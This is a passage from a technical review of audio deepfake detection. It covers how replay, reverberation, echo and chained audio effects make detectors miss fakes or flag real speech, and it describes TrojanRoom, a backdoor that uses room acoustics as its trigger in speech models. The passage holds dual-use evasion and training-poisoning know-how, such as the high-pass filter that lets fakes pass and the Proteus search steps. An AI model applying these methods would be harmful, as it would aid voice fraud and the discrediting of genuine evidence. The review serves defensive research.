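| Bark | 82.6 | 83.0 | 40.7 | 56.9 |
| VITS | 82.2 | 75.7 | 53.4 | 65.8 |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 66.3 | 76.2 |
| XTTS v2 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 73.6 |
| Real people | 98.3 | 99.9 | 97.7 | 98.6 |

After replay, results for real speech were almost unchanged, but detection of fake speech fell by 29 to 42 percentage points, depending on the generator. How easily the detector caught a generator's speech before replay did not predict how well it would do afterward. It caught every XTTS v2 fake in the original files but missed about 41% after re-recording.

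The four generators supplied equal numbers of clips, so averaging their miss rates shows that the detector missed about 9% of the original fakes and 45% of the re-recorded ones. The EER rose less, from 4.7% to 18.2%, but the higher figure assumes a new threshold, which few operators could choose without a labelled sample of the attacks.

The researchers retrained the detector with impulse responses measured in the same 109 set-ups as the test recordings. This lowered the EER on re-recorded speech to 11.0%, compared with 2.2% on the original files. At the fixed threshold, the detector still missed about 32% of the re-recorded fakes. A real defender would probably do worse, since few would have an impulse response from the attacker's own loudspeaker and microphone.

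Replay seems to harm detectors more than simulated reverberation does. With AASIST and wav2vec 2.0, recorded room responses raised the EER by 1.7 percentage points in Luong and colleagues' test, while physical replay raised it by 13.5 points in this one. The two tests used different training data and fakes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Müller and colleagues also trained each detector three times, and the results varied a lot. Training on ASVspoof 2019 gave an average EER of 14.3% on the original files, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Luong and colleagues used the same architecture and training data but reported only one result for each version. Chance differences between training runs could explain some of the surprising entries in their table, including the 8.30%.

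### Removing the traces or covering them

Müller and colleagues infer that replay removes traces that detectors use to recognise synthetic speech. Their main evidence is a control experiment in which they added Gaussian, white or pink noise to the original files, at signal-to-noise ratios between 15 and 40 decibels, and retested the detector. Accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points for Bark and 0.2 for XTTS v2, stayed the same for XTTS v1.1 and real speech, and rose by 3.1 for VITS. Noise at these levels therefore cannot explain why the same detector lost 29 to 42 points after replay.

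This does not hold for all detectors. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams submitted detectors without seeing the test data. Gaussian noise at the same 15 to 40 decibels was among the most damaging alterations. The published scores imply that the leading team's detector, from the Politecnico di Milano, caught about 47% of noisy fakes, compared with 79% of unaltered ones. A detector from Purdue University caught almost none of the noisy fakes. Noise may therefore contribute to the harm from replay for some detectors, even though it contributed little for those of Müller and colleagues.

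The control uses steady noise, which also leaves out most of what a loudspeaker and microphone do to sound. They strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and a cheap loudspeaker may distort loud passages. A phone may also suppress noise and adjust the volume as it records.

Recording quality predicted detection only moderately. Müller and colleagues scored each set-up using PESQ, the program that estimates sound quality, and found a correlation of 0.51 with detection accuracy. Differences in PESQ account for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy between set-ups. The correlation for listeners' ratings was 0.42. Neither measure separates the effects of the room from those of the equipment.

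SAFE gives a rougher comparison of added reverberation and real playback, because its organisers altered the fakes in several ways. Judging by its scores, the Milan detector caught 58% of fakes with added reverberation, 42% with car noise, 32% of those played aloud and re-recorded, and 24% of those with all three alterations. Playback reduced detection more than reverberation alone, but nobody matched the strength of the reverberation to that of the playback room. The organisers had also chosen these alterations because they worked well against their own detectors, so the results are weak evidence of how ordinary rooms affect detection.

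In many replay tests, the room has little chance to affect the recording. For *EchoFake*, a dataset that includes both replayed and unreplayed speech, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025), in *EchoFake*, placed most of their microphones only 15 or 50 centimetres from the loudspeaker. If a loudspeaker radiates equally in all directions, its direct and reflected sound are equally strong at a distance of about

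0.057 √(V / T60) metres

where V is the room's volume in cubic metres. EchoFake's smaller room has a volume of 49 cubic metres. If its T60 were 0.5 seconds, this distance would be about 57 centimetres. The DRR would then be about 11 decibels at 15 centimetres and 1 decibel at 50. In the larger meeting room, with the same T60, the ratios would be about 20 and 10 decibels. At such short distances, the equipment could easily change the recording more than the room does.

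Equipment alters the spectrum in distinctive ways. *ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares recordings of the same sentence played through two loudspeakers and recorded with the same phone. The loudspeakers weakened high frequencies differently, especially above 4,000 Hz. Smart glasses tended to distort the spectrum more than phones did. Loudspeakers also send sound out in a different directional pattern from a human mouth, and *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) uses this difference to detect replay with several microphones.

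The loss of high frequencies cannot be the whole explanation, although a loudspeaker could remove a synthesiser's traces there. When Rubio and colleagues removed everything above 4,000 Hz from the fakes in ASVspoof 2019, the fakes did not become appreciably harder for their five detectors to detect. The detection cost either fell or rose by no more than about 5%.

Direct evidence also shows that some traces of synthesis survive replay. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors to sort speech into four classes: real, fake, replayed real and replayed fake. With familiar equipment and speech generators, a wav2vec 2.0 detector had F1 scores of about 98% for both replayed classes. This score combines the share of a class that the detector finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. The detector could not have separated the two replayed classes if replay had erased every difference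 between real and synthetic speech.

The detector might have told replayed real speech from replayed fakes by how the speech was first recorded, rather than by a trace of synthesis. The real speech came from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, so unlike the fakes, it had already passed through a volunteer's microphone before the researchers replayed it. With unfamiliar equipment and generators, the F1 scores fell to 40% for replayed real speech and 49% for replayed fakes, so whatever the detector had learned did not generalise well.

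Replay may also add cues that detectors associate with real speech. Trapeznikov and colleagues suggest that playing a fake aloud and recording it adds the marks of a complete recording chain, including an amplifier, a room and a microphone. Synthetic files normally lack these marks, so a detector may have learned to treat them as evidence that a recording is real. It could then give less weight to the synthesiser's traces, even if they are still present.

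Müller and colleagues' retraining is compatible with this explanation. An impulse response measured through a loudspeaker and microphone includes their effect on the sound as well as the room's reflections. Training on these responses raised detection of the re-recorded fakes by 10 to 16 points, which suggests that many of these fakes still contained usable traces. The remaining errors could come from information that replay destroyed, or from changes that convolution cannot reproduce, such as loudspeaker distortion and a phone's noise suppression.

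Müller and colleagues' inference is therefore too strong if it means that replay erases the evidence of synthesis. A safer conclusion is that replay makes much of that evidence useless to detectors trained on clean files. Recording the same fakes through good and poor equipment, both in a room with almost no reflections and in an ordinary room, would show how much of the effect comes from the equipment and how much from the room.

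### Detectors that called everything fake

Some detectors failed in the opposite way, labelling nearly all re-recorded speech as fake, even when it was real. Müller and colleagues report this for detectors trained on older datasets such as ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild, a collection of clips from the internet. They attribute it to shortcut learning, in which a detector relies on an accidental difference between the classes in its training data. If the fakes in a dataset are noisier than the real recordings, a detector can do well by treating noise as a sign of a fake. Re-recording adds noise to both real and fake speech, so such a detector labels both as fake.

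The accuracy figures fit this account. Half the clips in ReplayDF are real, so a detector that calls them all fake is right 50% of the time. The detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 averaged 55.1%, and those trained on In-the-Wild averaged 52.9%. Part of the failure was due to a badly placed threshold. The EER for training on ASVspoof 2019 was 34.7%, so a threshold chosen for the re-recorded speech would have given an accuracy of about 65%.

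*The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) demonstrates the mechanism in a controlled experiment. Researchers trained one detector on ordinary data and another on the same data with an inaudible watermark in every fake. The second detector had an equal error rate of only 0.7% when the fakes carried the watermark. But when the researchers added the watermark to real recordings, that detector labelled 58% of them as fake, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary detector.

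For ASVspoof 2019, however, sound quality may not be the main shortcut. Rubio and colleagues compared eleven properties of real and fake speech in the ASVspoof datasets and found that signal quality hardly differed between the classes, while silence differed far more. Research summarised in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) found that real clips in ASVspoof 2019 have significantly longer silences at the beginning and end than fake clips. A model that used only the length of the opening silence performed well above chance.

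Detectors do use this cue. When Rubio and colleagues put four seconds of silence before each fake, the detection cost of one detector rose from 0.004 to about 0.26. Another detector, whose training included trimming the silences, had largely stopped relying on the cue. Its cost rose less, from 0.203 to about 0.30, but was higher than the first detector's both with and without the added silence.

The loss of silence could also explain the results on ReplayDF. Re-recording fills quiet passages with background noise and lingering reverberation. A detector that has learned to associate silence at the start and end of a clip with real speech might therefore label every re-recorded clip as fake. Müller and colleagues did not test this. Trimming the silences before and after replay would be a simple test.

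Either explanation seems to conflict with Luong and colleagues' results, because their detectors were also trained on ASVspoof 2019 but mistook more fakes for real speech when reverberation was added. The results may differ because their simulated reverberation did not add the background noise of a physical recording, and because they had trained their detectors with added noise, which should have made noise a less useful sign of fakery. A detector's training may therefore determine whether a change to the sound helps a fake pass or exposes it.

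### Replays over the telephone

Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, studied a more realistic case at Microsoft. Eighty participants made legitimate and fraudulent calls to a staged call centre, using fake voices from ten speech generators. Some fed the fake voice directly into the phone, and others played it through a loudspeaker.

The researchers set the detectors to reject 1% of real speech. Their best overall system missed 11.8% of the fakes fed directly into the phone and 23.7% of those played through a loudspeaker. Both kinds of fake passed through the telephone network, so the network is unlikely to explain the difference. But the experiment did not compare the same clips under both conditions, so differences between callers or voices could have contributed.

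These results are further evidence that lost high frequencies are not the whole explanation. The detectors processed all speech at 8,000 samples a second, a rate that cannot represent frequencies above 4,000 Hz. The researchers also removed silent passages, so the detectors could not rely on the length of the silences.

Adding about 70,000 realistic recordings, which had passed through phone calls, to the training data improved detection in the staged calls more than adding about 480,000 recordings of other speech, many processed with components of speech synthesisers. A detector with 3.6 million parameters, trained on all the available data, outperformed detectors about 90 times larger that were trained only on ordinary datasets.

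In the new training recordings, however, all the speech played through loudspeakers was fake, so the detector could have learned to treat loudspeaker sound as a sign of fakery. That would help a bank that expects a live caller, but would mislead a journalist checking a genuine speech recorded from a television.

### Real speech that someone has replayed

Reported error rates depend heavily on whether replayed real speech counts as an attack. In EchoFake's test with unfamiliar equipment, three detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 had EERs of 43% to 46%, not far from chance. But Zhang and colleagues count replayed real speech as spoofed, and it makes up a third of the spoofed clips in that test.

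Suppose a detector recognised synthetic speech perfectly but could not tell whether somebody had replayed real speech. If its threshold rejected a share x of all human speech, it would wrongly accept (1 − x)/3 of the spoofed clips. The two error rates are equal when x = (1 − x)/3, which gives an EER of 25%. More than half of the reported EER could come from the choice of labels. The actual detectors did worse than this hypothetical one, so they also missed some synthetic speech, but the figures do not show that they were almost useless for recognising it.

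Training on EchoFake reduced the wav2vec 2.0 detector's EER from 42.9% to 11.9%. It then caught 97.1% of replayed fakes, even with unfamiliar equipment and speech generators, but only 67.6% of replayed real speech. The detector can reject a replayed fake for being either synthetic or replayed, but it can reject replayed real speech only for being replayed. Replay detection is a separate defence that can use clues in the room's acoustics.

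He and colleagues built a detector, ReplayFactor, that tests separately whether speech is synthetic and whether someone has replayed it. It combines a large pre-trained speech network with simpler measurements of the spectrum. On EchoFake's unfamiliar conditions, its EER was 3.05%, compared with 8.11% without the spectral measurements. This suggests that the measurements capture effects of the equipment that the network misses.

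The researchers also recorded about 185,000 replays of fake Chinese speech, using 22 speech generators and 90 pairs of playback and recording devices. An existing public detector recognised only 55.4% of them as fake. After training on some of these recordings, the ReplayFactor detector correctly labelled 97.0% of replayed fakes from generators it had not encountered, but only 83.0% of those from unfamiliar devices and 73.8% when both were new.

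Training on one collection of replays also gave limited protection against another. He and colleagues trained ReplayFactor on EchoFake, which covers sixteen combinations of devices, distances and rooms, and tested it on ReplayDF. Its F1 score for replayed fakes was 40.3%, compared with 13.7% to 25.9% for five other detectors. These scores exaggerate the practical failure, because a replayed fake labelled only "fake" counts as an error even though a bank would still reject it. Even so, a defender cannot assume that a detector trained on a collection like EchoFake will recognise a fake played through different equipment.

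## Searching everyday audio effects for a detector's weak points

An attacker who adds one room's reverberation to a fake, or replays it once, is guessing what will mislead a detector. A more systematic attacker tries many alterations and watches the detector's output. Testers can use the same method to find weaknesses before attackers do. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), who also made ReplayDF, tested detectors this way in *DeePen*, using simple audio effects.

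### Seventeen effects on ten detectors

The researchers took 200 real and 200 fake clips from each of two datasets, ASVspoof 2019 and MLAAD, a newer collection that covers more than 55 speech generators. They altered the clips with one effect at a time, such as background music, MP3 compression, a change of pitch or an echo, and chose the settings at random. They then ran the altered clips through six academic and four commercial detectors, without knowing how the detectors worked. The published figures leave out one commercial detector, which tended to label even unaltered speech as fake.

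Echo was one of the effects that caused the most errors on real speech. On both datasets, only time stretching and pitch shifting caused more errors on average across the three remaining commercial detectors. For the academic detectors, echo ranked second of the 17 effects on MLAAD but only eighth on ASVspoof 2019.

The averages hide large differences between products. The table gives the percentage of clips that each commercial detector labelled correctly, without and with echo.

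| Speech | System I | System II | System III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, ASVspoof 2019 | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 95 → 22 |
| Real, MLAAD | 100 → 42 | 100 → 96 | 82 → 2 |
| Fake, ASVspoof 2019 | 99 → 98 | 96 → 96 | 98 → 100 |
| Fake, MLAAD | 94 → 98 | 99 → 90 | 100 → 99 |

Echo made detectors classify real speech as fake but rarely helped fakes pass as real. It raised the academic detectors' average accuracy on MLAAD's fakes from 80% to 96%, but that is no real improvement if a detector labels almost everything with an echo as fake. A fraudster would do better with a high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies. It reduced System I's detection of MLAAD fakes from 94% to 13%.

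The echo in these tests arrived between 0.1 and 1 second after the original sound, so the reflected path would have to be at least 34 metres longer than the direct one, which is not much like an ordinary room. *DeePen* also tested a separate reverb effect, which hardly changed any commercial detector's accuracy on fakes and lowered it by at most 10 percentage points on real speech. The paper describes this effect only by a "decay factor" between 1 and 10, so the kind of room it represents is unclear. Other reverberation can do more harm. *Audio Deepfake Detection Under Post-Processing Attack* (Schäfer, Choi and Steinebach, 2025) tested 13 effects, including impulse responses, on two detectors and found that both became significantly worse.

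### What retraining repaired

Müller and colleagues then trained their own detector, a combination of wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST, both with and without the altered clips. Training on all 17 effects raised its accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 speech with added echo from 59.9% to 93.6%.

| Effect at test time | Real speech labelled correctly | Fake speech labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% → 100.0% | 99.2% → 98.2% |
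| Echo | 20.0% → 96.8% | 99.8% → 90.4% |
| Pitch shift | 11.0% → 95.2% | 99.0% → 65.2% |
| Time stretch | 3.0% → 94.8% | 100.0% → 74.2% |

Before retraining, the detector classified most altered speech as fake. Afterwards it accepted nearly all the real speech but missed more fakes, including 9.6% of those with an echo, up from 0.2%. Retraining probably made it ignore the marks of each effect, leaving only the synthesiser's traces to rely on, which the effect may partly hide. Retraining is still worthwhile, because a detector that rejects 80% of echoed real speech is useless on such recordings. But it gives an attacker a better chance of passing off a fake, especially by changing the pitch.

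A defender also has to anticipate echo specifically, because training on other effects gives little protection against it. Training on echo alone improved accuracy on echoed speech by 32.6 percentage points. Training on time stretching, the best substitute, improved it by 6.0 points, and training on *DeePen*'s reverb effect by only 2.5. Some other effects were easier to substitute. For example, training on time stretching protected against pitch shifting about as well as training on pitch shifting did. The researchers could therefore drop eight of the 17 effects from training with almost no loss of average accuracy, but they had to keep echo.

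### Building chains of effects

A recording often undergoes several changes in a row, such as reverberation in a room, a volume adjustment on a phone and compression during an internet call. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) describe a program that searches chains of such changes for weaknesses in a detector sold by their employer, Resemble AI. The program has black-box access to the detector, which scores recordings from 0 (real) to 1 (fake).

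It draws on 35 effects, or about 110 versions once different settings count separately. MP3 compression, for example, comes at five levels of quality. Trying every chain of three would take about 1.3 million attempts per clip, so the program adds one effect at a time and extends only the most promising chains. Suppose it has found that synthetic reverberation raises the score of a real clip by 0.78. The next step runs as follows:

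1. Add each compatible effect to the reverberant clip, except reverberation again. This produces about a hundred new versions, one with MP3 compression, one with pink noise and so on.
2. Transcribe every version with Whisper. Discard those whose transcript has a word error rate of 15% or more relative to the original's.
3. Compare speaker embeddings, and discard any version whose similarity to the original voice is 0.80 or less on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.
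4. Submit the remaining versions to the detector and measure how far each score has moved from that of the unaltered clip.
5. Rank the chains by the size of the movement, in either direction, and keep the best for the next step.

The search stops when longer chains bring little further gain. Discarding versions with garbled words or an unrecognisable voice before step 4 saves queries. It also keeps the search realistic, since such versions would be of little use to a fraudster or someone discrediting a recording.

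In the published run, the program built 17,405 chains of two or three effects from eight clips. It discarded 12,558 (72%) and kept 4,847. The paper does not report how many chains survived each ranking. Keeping ten per clip would give about 17,440 candidates over two steps, so ten is a reasonable guess.

### Real speech that looks fake

The 100 chains that moved the score most all made real speech look fake. In one of the strongest, synthetic reverberation raised the score by 0.78, and Opus, a format common in internet calls, raised it by a further 0.21. The total rise of 0.99 took the score from almost 0 (real) to almost 1 (fake). With a threshold of 0.5, reverberation alone would have changed the verdict. In another chain, an echo raised the score by 0.77 and simulated gaps in an internet call raised it by 0.15.

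Five of the six chains printed in the paper include an echo, synthetic reverberation or a simulated room. These examples show that reverberation can account for most of a successful chain's effect. Müller and colleagues chose the six for variety, so the examples do not show that reverberation dominated the top 100.

The researchers suggest that the effects leave glitches like those of early speech synthesisers, but they regard the cause as an open question. Alternatively, the detector may have been trained on too narrow a range of real speech. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, point out that the real speech in most datasets lacks variety and often comes from a single setting and style, such as clean recordings of people reading aloud. A detector trained on such speech may flag anything else as possibly fake.

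Harmless processing can also make real speech look fake to other detectors. In *AUDDT* (2025), a detector labelled 82% of real recordings as fake after software cleaned up the speech. *The Watermark Shortcut* found a similar weakness in a commercial detector. Adding an inaudible watermark to 100 real English clips raised its false-alarm rate from 4% to 13%, and the vendor confirmed that its training data contained many fakes with that watermark. Re-recording mostly had the opposite effect in ReplayDF, helping fakes pass as real.

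The result from *Proteus* is narrower than the number of chains suggests, because the test used only eight clips, four real and four fake, and all the scores came from one company's detector. Because the search extends its own best chains, many of the top 100 may begin with the same effects and work for the same reason. They could also come largely from one unusually vulnerable clip, since *Proteus* does not report how they were distributed across clips. Testing a few hundred recordings from varied speakers and settings would show whether the pattern holds.

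The company withheld the settings of each effect, which makes the findings harder to misuse but also prevents outsiders from reproducing them. Outsiders also can't tell whether the damaging reverberation resembled that of a small room or a very large one. It is unclear whether the altered clips would sound natural, because software, rather than human listeners, evaluated the words and the voice.

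The paper's evidence that effects interact is also suggestive. In one chain, a simulated room raised the score by 0.16, automatic volume control by 0.13 and MP3 compression by 0.51. The researchers conclude that the volume control made the signal more vulnerable to MP3 compression. But many detectors produce their scores with a curve that is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 1, so the same compression would move a score of about 0.3 much further than a score near 0, whatever had raised it. Applying MP3 compression straight after the simulated room, with the same settings and clip, would help separate the two explanations.

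Müller and colleagues also propose a search that learns which effect to add next. It keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of how much the score will eventually move if effect a follows effect s, and corrects the estimate after each trial:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the movement just observed, s′ is the new last effect, the maximum is over possible next effects a′, and α sets the size of the correction. With 35 effects and an empty starting point, the table has only 36 × 35 = 1,260 entries, so it could guide a search for longer chains. But it records only the last effect, so volume control after a simulated room would share the same entries as volume control after music. The researchers had not finished testing this method, and all the published results come from the simpler search.

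Resemble AI adds the strongest chains to the detector's training data, applying them to both real and fake speech, and then repeats the search. The paper does not report error rates before and after this retraining, so readers cannot check whether it made the detector miss more fakes. In *DeePen*, some of the improvement on real speech after retraining came with more missed fakes.

### Discrediting a genuine recording

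Someone caught on tape may want a detector to label the recording fake. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss authentic evidence as fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend." *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who is confronted with a video of an unlawful order and replies that someone cloned the audio. Such a claim can delay a trial and force costly disputes between experts, even if the court eventually rejects it.

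Claiming without evidence that a video is fake often fails to discredit it. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that Iowa's Supreme Court upheld the use of a video against a man convicted of sexual abuse. His lawyer had cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a man in Sudan who tweeted that authentic footage was AI-generated misled relatively fewer people than actual deepfakes did. Many of those who replied distrusted him because of his reputation.

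A detector's verdict would appear to give technical support to claims that a genuine recording is fake. Someone could download a damaging clip, add reverberation and compression, post the altered copy and publish a screenshot of the detector labelling it fake. This would probably work best online, where copies circulate without a clear origin. In court, the other side could produce the original file and show that it scored differently. But if the original was recorded in an echoing hall and sent through a messaging app, the detector might label it fake even without tampering.

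Listeners may already be inclined to believe the accusation. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, had 1,768 people judge clips in an online game and compared the results with a similar study from 2021. Accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The researchers interpret this as growing distrust of genuine recordings. However, the two studies did not use the same recordings and the players chose to take part, which could explain some of the fall.

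In Resemble AI's announcement of *Proteus*, Müller and colleagues call false alarms "the right failure mode" for a security product, since a missed fake can cost a bank its customers' money. They see the liar's dividend as a narrower risk than everyday false alarms, such as a call centre flagging an honest caller. That ranking is sensible for a bank, which can ask the caller for another form of identification, but poor for a journalist or a court, where a false alarm could discredit genuine evidence. They add that the study found no reliable way to make fakes pass. This is weak reassurance because the study tested only four fakes, and in *DeePen* a single high-pass filter made fakes pass one of the commercial detectors.

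### Reverberation when speech has a background

Genuine recordings usually contain background sound as well as speech, and an attacker can fabricate either. In *MixedTruth*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assembled 4,917 hours of audio that combines real or synthetic speech with real or synthetic background sound, such as traffic or rain. They also built TruMix, a detector that judges the speech and the background separately. They altered 1,000 recordings in various ways and compared TruMix with Nes2Net-X, an existing detector that gives one verdict for the whole recording. The table shows the share of recordings with synthetic content that each detector accepted as real.

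| Alteration | TruMix | Nes2Net-X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.70% | 30.30% |
| Small room, speech only | 7.90% | 24.30% |
| Small room, speech and background | 4.50% | 24.60% |
| Large room, speech only | 22.40% | 16.00% |
| Large room, speech and background | 16.00% | 17.50% |
| Random combination of effects | 6.10% | 34.50% |

The large room hurt TruMix more. With reverberation on the speech alone, its error rate rose almost fivefold, while that of Nes2Net-X fell by nearly half. Reverberation may have helped Nes2Net-X recognise fakes, or, like the detectors tested with echo in *DeePen*, Nes2Net-X may have begun to label more of everything fake. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often either detector rejected real recordings with added reverberation, which would settle the question. They also do not give a reverberation time for the large room.

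TruMix was largely robust to random combinations of effects but vulnerable to one well-chosen effect, which shows why an attacker would search for effects instead of adding them at random.

TruMix made fewer errors when the background had the same reverberation as the speech. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to TruMix's ability to compare speech with background. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the mismatch between reverberant speech and a dry background should have been easier to catch. Reverberation may instead have led TruMix to label the background synthetic, which was enough to prevent the recording from passing as real. Separate error rates for speech and background would show which explanation is right.

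## A room's acoustics as the trigger of a backdoor

The attacks described so far exploit mistakes that a finished classifier already makes. A backdoor attacker creates the mistake by tampering with the model's training. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a short tone, to some of the training recordings and changes their labels to a chosen target, such as the command "yes". The model learns to output "yes" when a recording contains the tone and to recognise words as usual when it doesn't. It passes ordinary tests because they don't include the tone, which the attacker plays only when they want the wrong output.

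*Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes TrojanRoom, a backdoor attack triggered by the reverberation of one particular room. The model is trained to respond to the room's existing reverberation, so the attacker only has to walk in and speak normally. AdvReverb, an earlier project with the same lead author, instead designs a reverberation to fool a model that has already been trained.

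### Why rooms spoil many added triggers

An added trigger d has the same weakness as added adversarial noise. The model learns d from audio files, but playing it in a room turns it into d * h, which may be too different to activate the backdoor. Some researchers avoid this problem by testing only with files. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), for example, adds clicks digitally in both training and testing.

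A trigger made of reverberation does not have this problem. The model learns from recordings of the form x * h, and live speech in the room reaches the microphone in the same form. Chen and colleagues first tested this in a meeting room. They measured its impulse response, applied it to 10% of the training recordings and changed the labels of those recordings to the target label. When they played new speech from 1.5 metres away, a command recogniser and a speaker-recognition model returned the target label about 98% of the time.

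Some added triggers do survive playback. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas and Conti (2021) activated a backdoor in an Android app by playing a sound too high-pitched for people to hear. A similar trigger at 21,000 Hz worked poorly in Chen and colleagues' tests, because most speech models use only frequencies below 8,000 Hz.

Audible triggers can also work. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, used a one-second siren as the trigger. When they played speech and the siren from loudspeakers a metre from the microphone, the tampered recogniser's word error rate was 81% to 83%, compared with about 25% for an untampered one. They aimed only to ruin the transcript, which is easier than producing a chosen output. Still, their result shows that Chen and colleagues' claim that the room stops the trigger from activating the backdoor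 does not always hold.

### Estimating the room

Measuring a room's response takes conspicuous equipment, so TrojanRoom estimates it from the room's size, the wall materials and the positions of the speaker and the device. A standard formula gives the reverberation time (T60). In the five test rooms, where the T60 ranged from 0.56 to 1.97 seconds, the estimates were within 0.06 seconds of the measured values. A neural network trained on responses from other rooms then generates many responses that fit the description, and the attacker applies these to the training recordings.

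The estimate matters because backdoors trained with responses from random rooms performed poorly. The attacker does not need to know anything about the model's design.

### Results on six systems

Chen and colleagues tested three command recognisers on Google Speech Commands, with vocabularies of 10 and 35 words. They also tested three speaker-recognition models on LibriSpeech, with 100 and 250 speakers. They used a loudspeaker in place of the attacker's voice. The table gives averages over the five rooms, and its arrows go from normal accuracy without the backdoor to normal accuracy with it.

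| Model | Normal accuracy, smaller task | Attack success, smaller task | Normal accuracy, larger task | Attack success, larger task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN (commands) | 83.6% → 81.5% | 93.2% | 79.0% → 78.5% | 98.5% |
| Att-RNN (commands) | 91.5% → 88.9% | 94.5% | 85.9% → 83.7% | 95.1% |
| BC-ResNet (commands) | 93.0% → 90.5% | 92.9% | 93.1% → 91.2% | 93.5% |
| X-Vector (speakers) | 93.0% → 94.5% | 97.4% | 94.0% → 95.3% | 100% |
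| DeepSpeaker (speakers) | 97.3% → 96.6% | 100% | 93.1% → 91.5% | 100% |
| ECAPA-TDNN (speakers) | 91.9% → 90.9% | 100% | 88.3% → 87.5% | 100% |

The attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on commands and more than 97% on speakers, and normal accuracy never fell by as much as 3 percentage points.

The attack was less reliable on commands spoken live. When five volunteers spoke from 1.5 metres away, its success rate ranged from 43% to 95% for commands and from 86% to 100% for speaker recognition. The models had not been trained on the volunteers' voices, which may explain part of the drop.

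### Sparing the room's ordinary users

Everybody who speaks in the room produces the trigger, so a backdoor that responded to reverberation alone would turn every command into the target command, and the system's owner would soon notice. Chen and colleagues therefore tampered with recordings from only one source class, either a word outside the command list or a speaker who was not enrolled. They kept the correct labels on the other recordings and added reverberation from other rooms to them.

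Suppose the source word is "bed" and the target is "yes". The model should label "bed" as "yes" in the attacker's room and as "unknown" elsewhere. It should still recognise "stop" in both places.

For speaker recognition, the separation seems less precise than the researchers suggest. None of the five volunteers' voices were in the training data, yet the backdoor worked for all of them. The model may have linked the trigger to unenrolled voices in general rather than to one particular voice. If so, the system could mistake an innocent visitor for the target user, which might expose the backdoor.

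The reported accuracy on normal speech may also make the attack look better than it is. In the meeting-room test, the normal speech came from a loudspeaker only 0.2 metres from the microphone, where reverberation is weak, and the main experiment used the same set-up. Chen and colleagues define normal speech to include reverberant speech from other classes, but they do not report accuracy on that speech separately. A better test would have enrolled users speak from where the attacker stands.

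### Position, furniture and similar rooms

The researchers tested the attack with the loudspeaker at 41 positions in a room of 6.80 by 5.85 metres, some of them more than 5 metres from the microphone. The attack on speaker recognition had a success rate of at least 86% at every position. For command recognition, the rate was above 81% at every position but one, where it fell to 63%. The attack was least successful close to the microphone, where there is less reverberation.

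Adding or removing chairs had little effect, but rearranging the desks and chairs greatly reduced the attack's success. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a change in the reverberation. That explanation is incomplete, because moving the speaker across the room also changes the path of every reflection, yet it reduced success far less. Measuring how each frequency band decayed before and after the rearrangement might show what the model had relied on.

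Tests with other rooms suggest that the model learns a type of room as well as an individual room. The researchers measured the acoustic responses of ten rooms, in five pairs with similar dimensions and wall materials, and simulated the attack on audio files. A backdoor trained for one room also worked in the other room of its pair 37% to 69% of the time for commands and 42% to 92% of the time for speaker recognition. In dissimilar rooms, it worked at most 43% of the time, and sometimes never.

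### Liveness checks and backdoor defences

Live speech passes through one room response. Replayed speech usually passes through two, one during recording and one during playback, as Gaubitch and Looney point out in *On the Role of Room Acoustics in Audio Presentation Attack Detection*. TrojanRoom's attacker speaks live, so a replay detector has no second response to find.

Chen and colleagues tested two liveness detectors, which had equal error rates of 19.2% and 12.7% on a standard set of replayed speech. The rates rose to 42.3% and 39.4% when the detectors had to separate the attackers' live speech from ordinary live speech. Because both kinds of speech were live, as in the tube attack, the higher rates are not really a failure of the detectors.

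Defences designed for backdoors did poorly too:

- One method deletes training recordings that produce unusual patterns inside the model. It deleted the most suspicious 15% but caught only 1.2% of the altered recordings for commands and 18.9% for speakers. Deleting recordings at random would have caught about 15%.
- Neural Cleanse looks for a small change that pushes inputs into one class unusually easily. The tampered command recogniser scored 1.94, just below the alarm threshold of 2. The method searches for added patterns, and the researchers could not make it work for reverberation.
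- Removing rarely active neurons and then retraining the model on clean data left the backdoor working until almost no neurons remained.

Some of the same researchers later developed a more promising detector, *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It queries the model with altered copies of each recording and checks whether the label changes. If the label stays the same after an alteration has destroyed the words, a trigger may be controlling it. If the label changes after a mild alteration that leaves the words intact, the alteration may have broken a fragile trigger. Across seven attacks, the detector had an average AUC of 0.98 and an equal error rate of 4.5%. These figures do not show how well it would detect a room's acoustics used as a trigger, because an average can hide a poor result for one kind of trigger.

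### What the classifier learns

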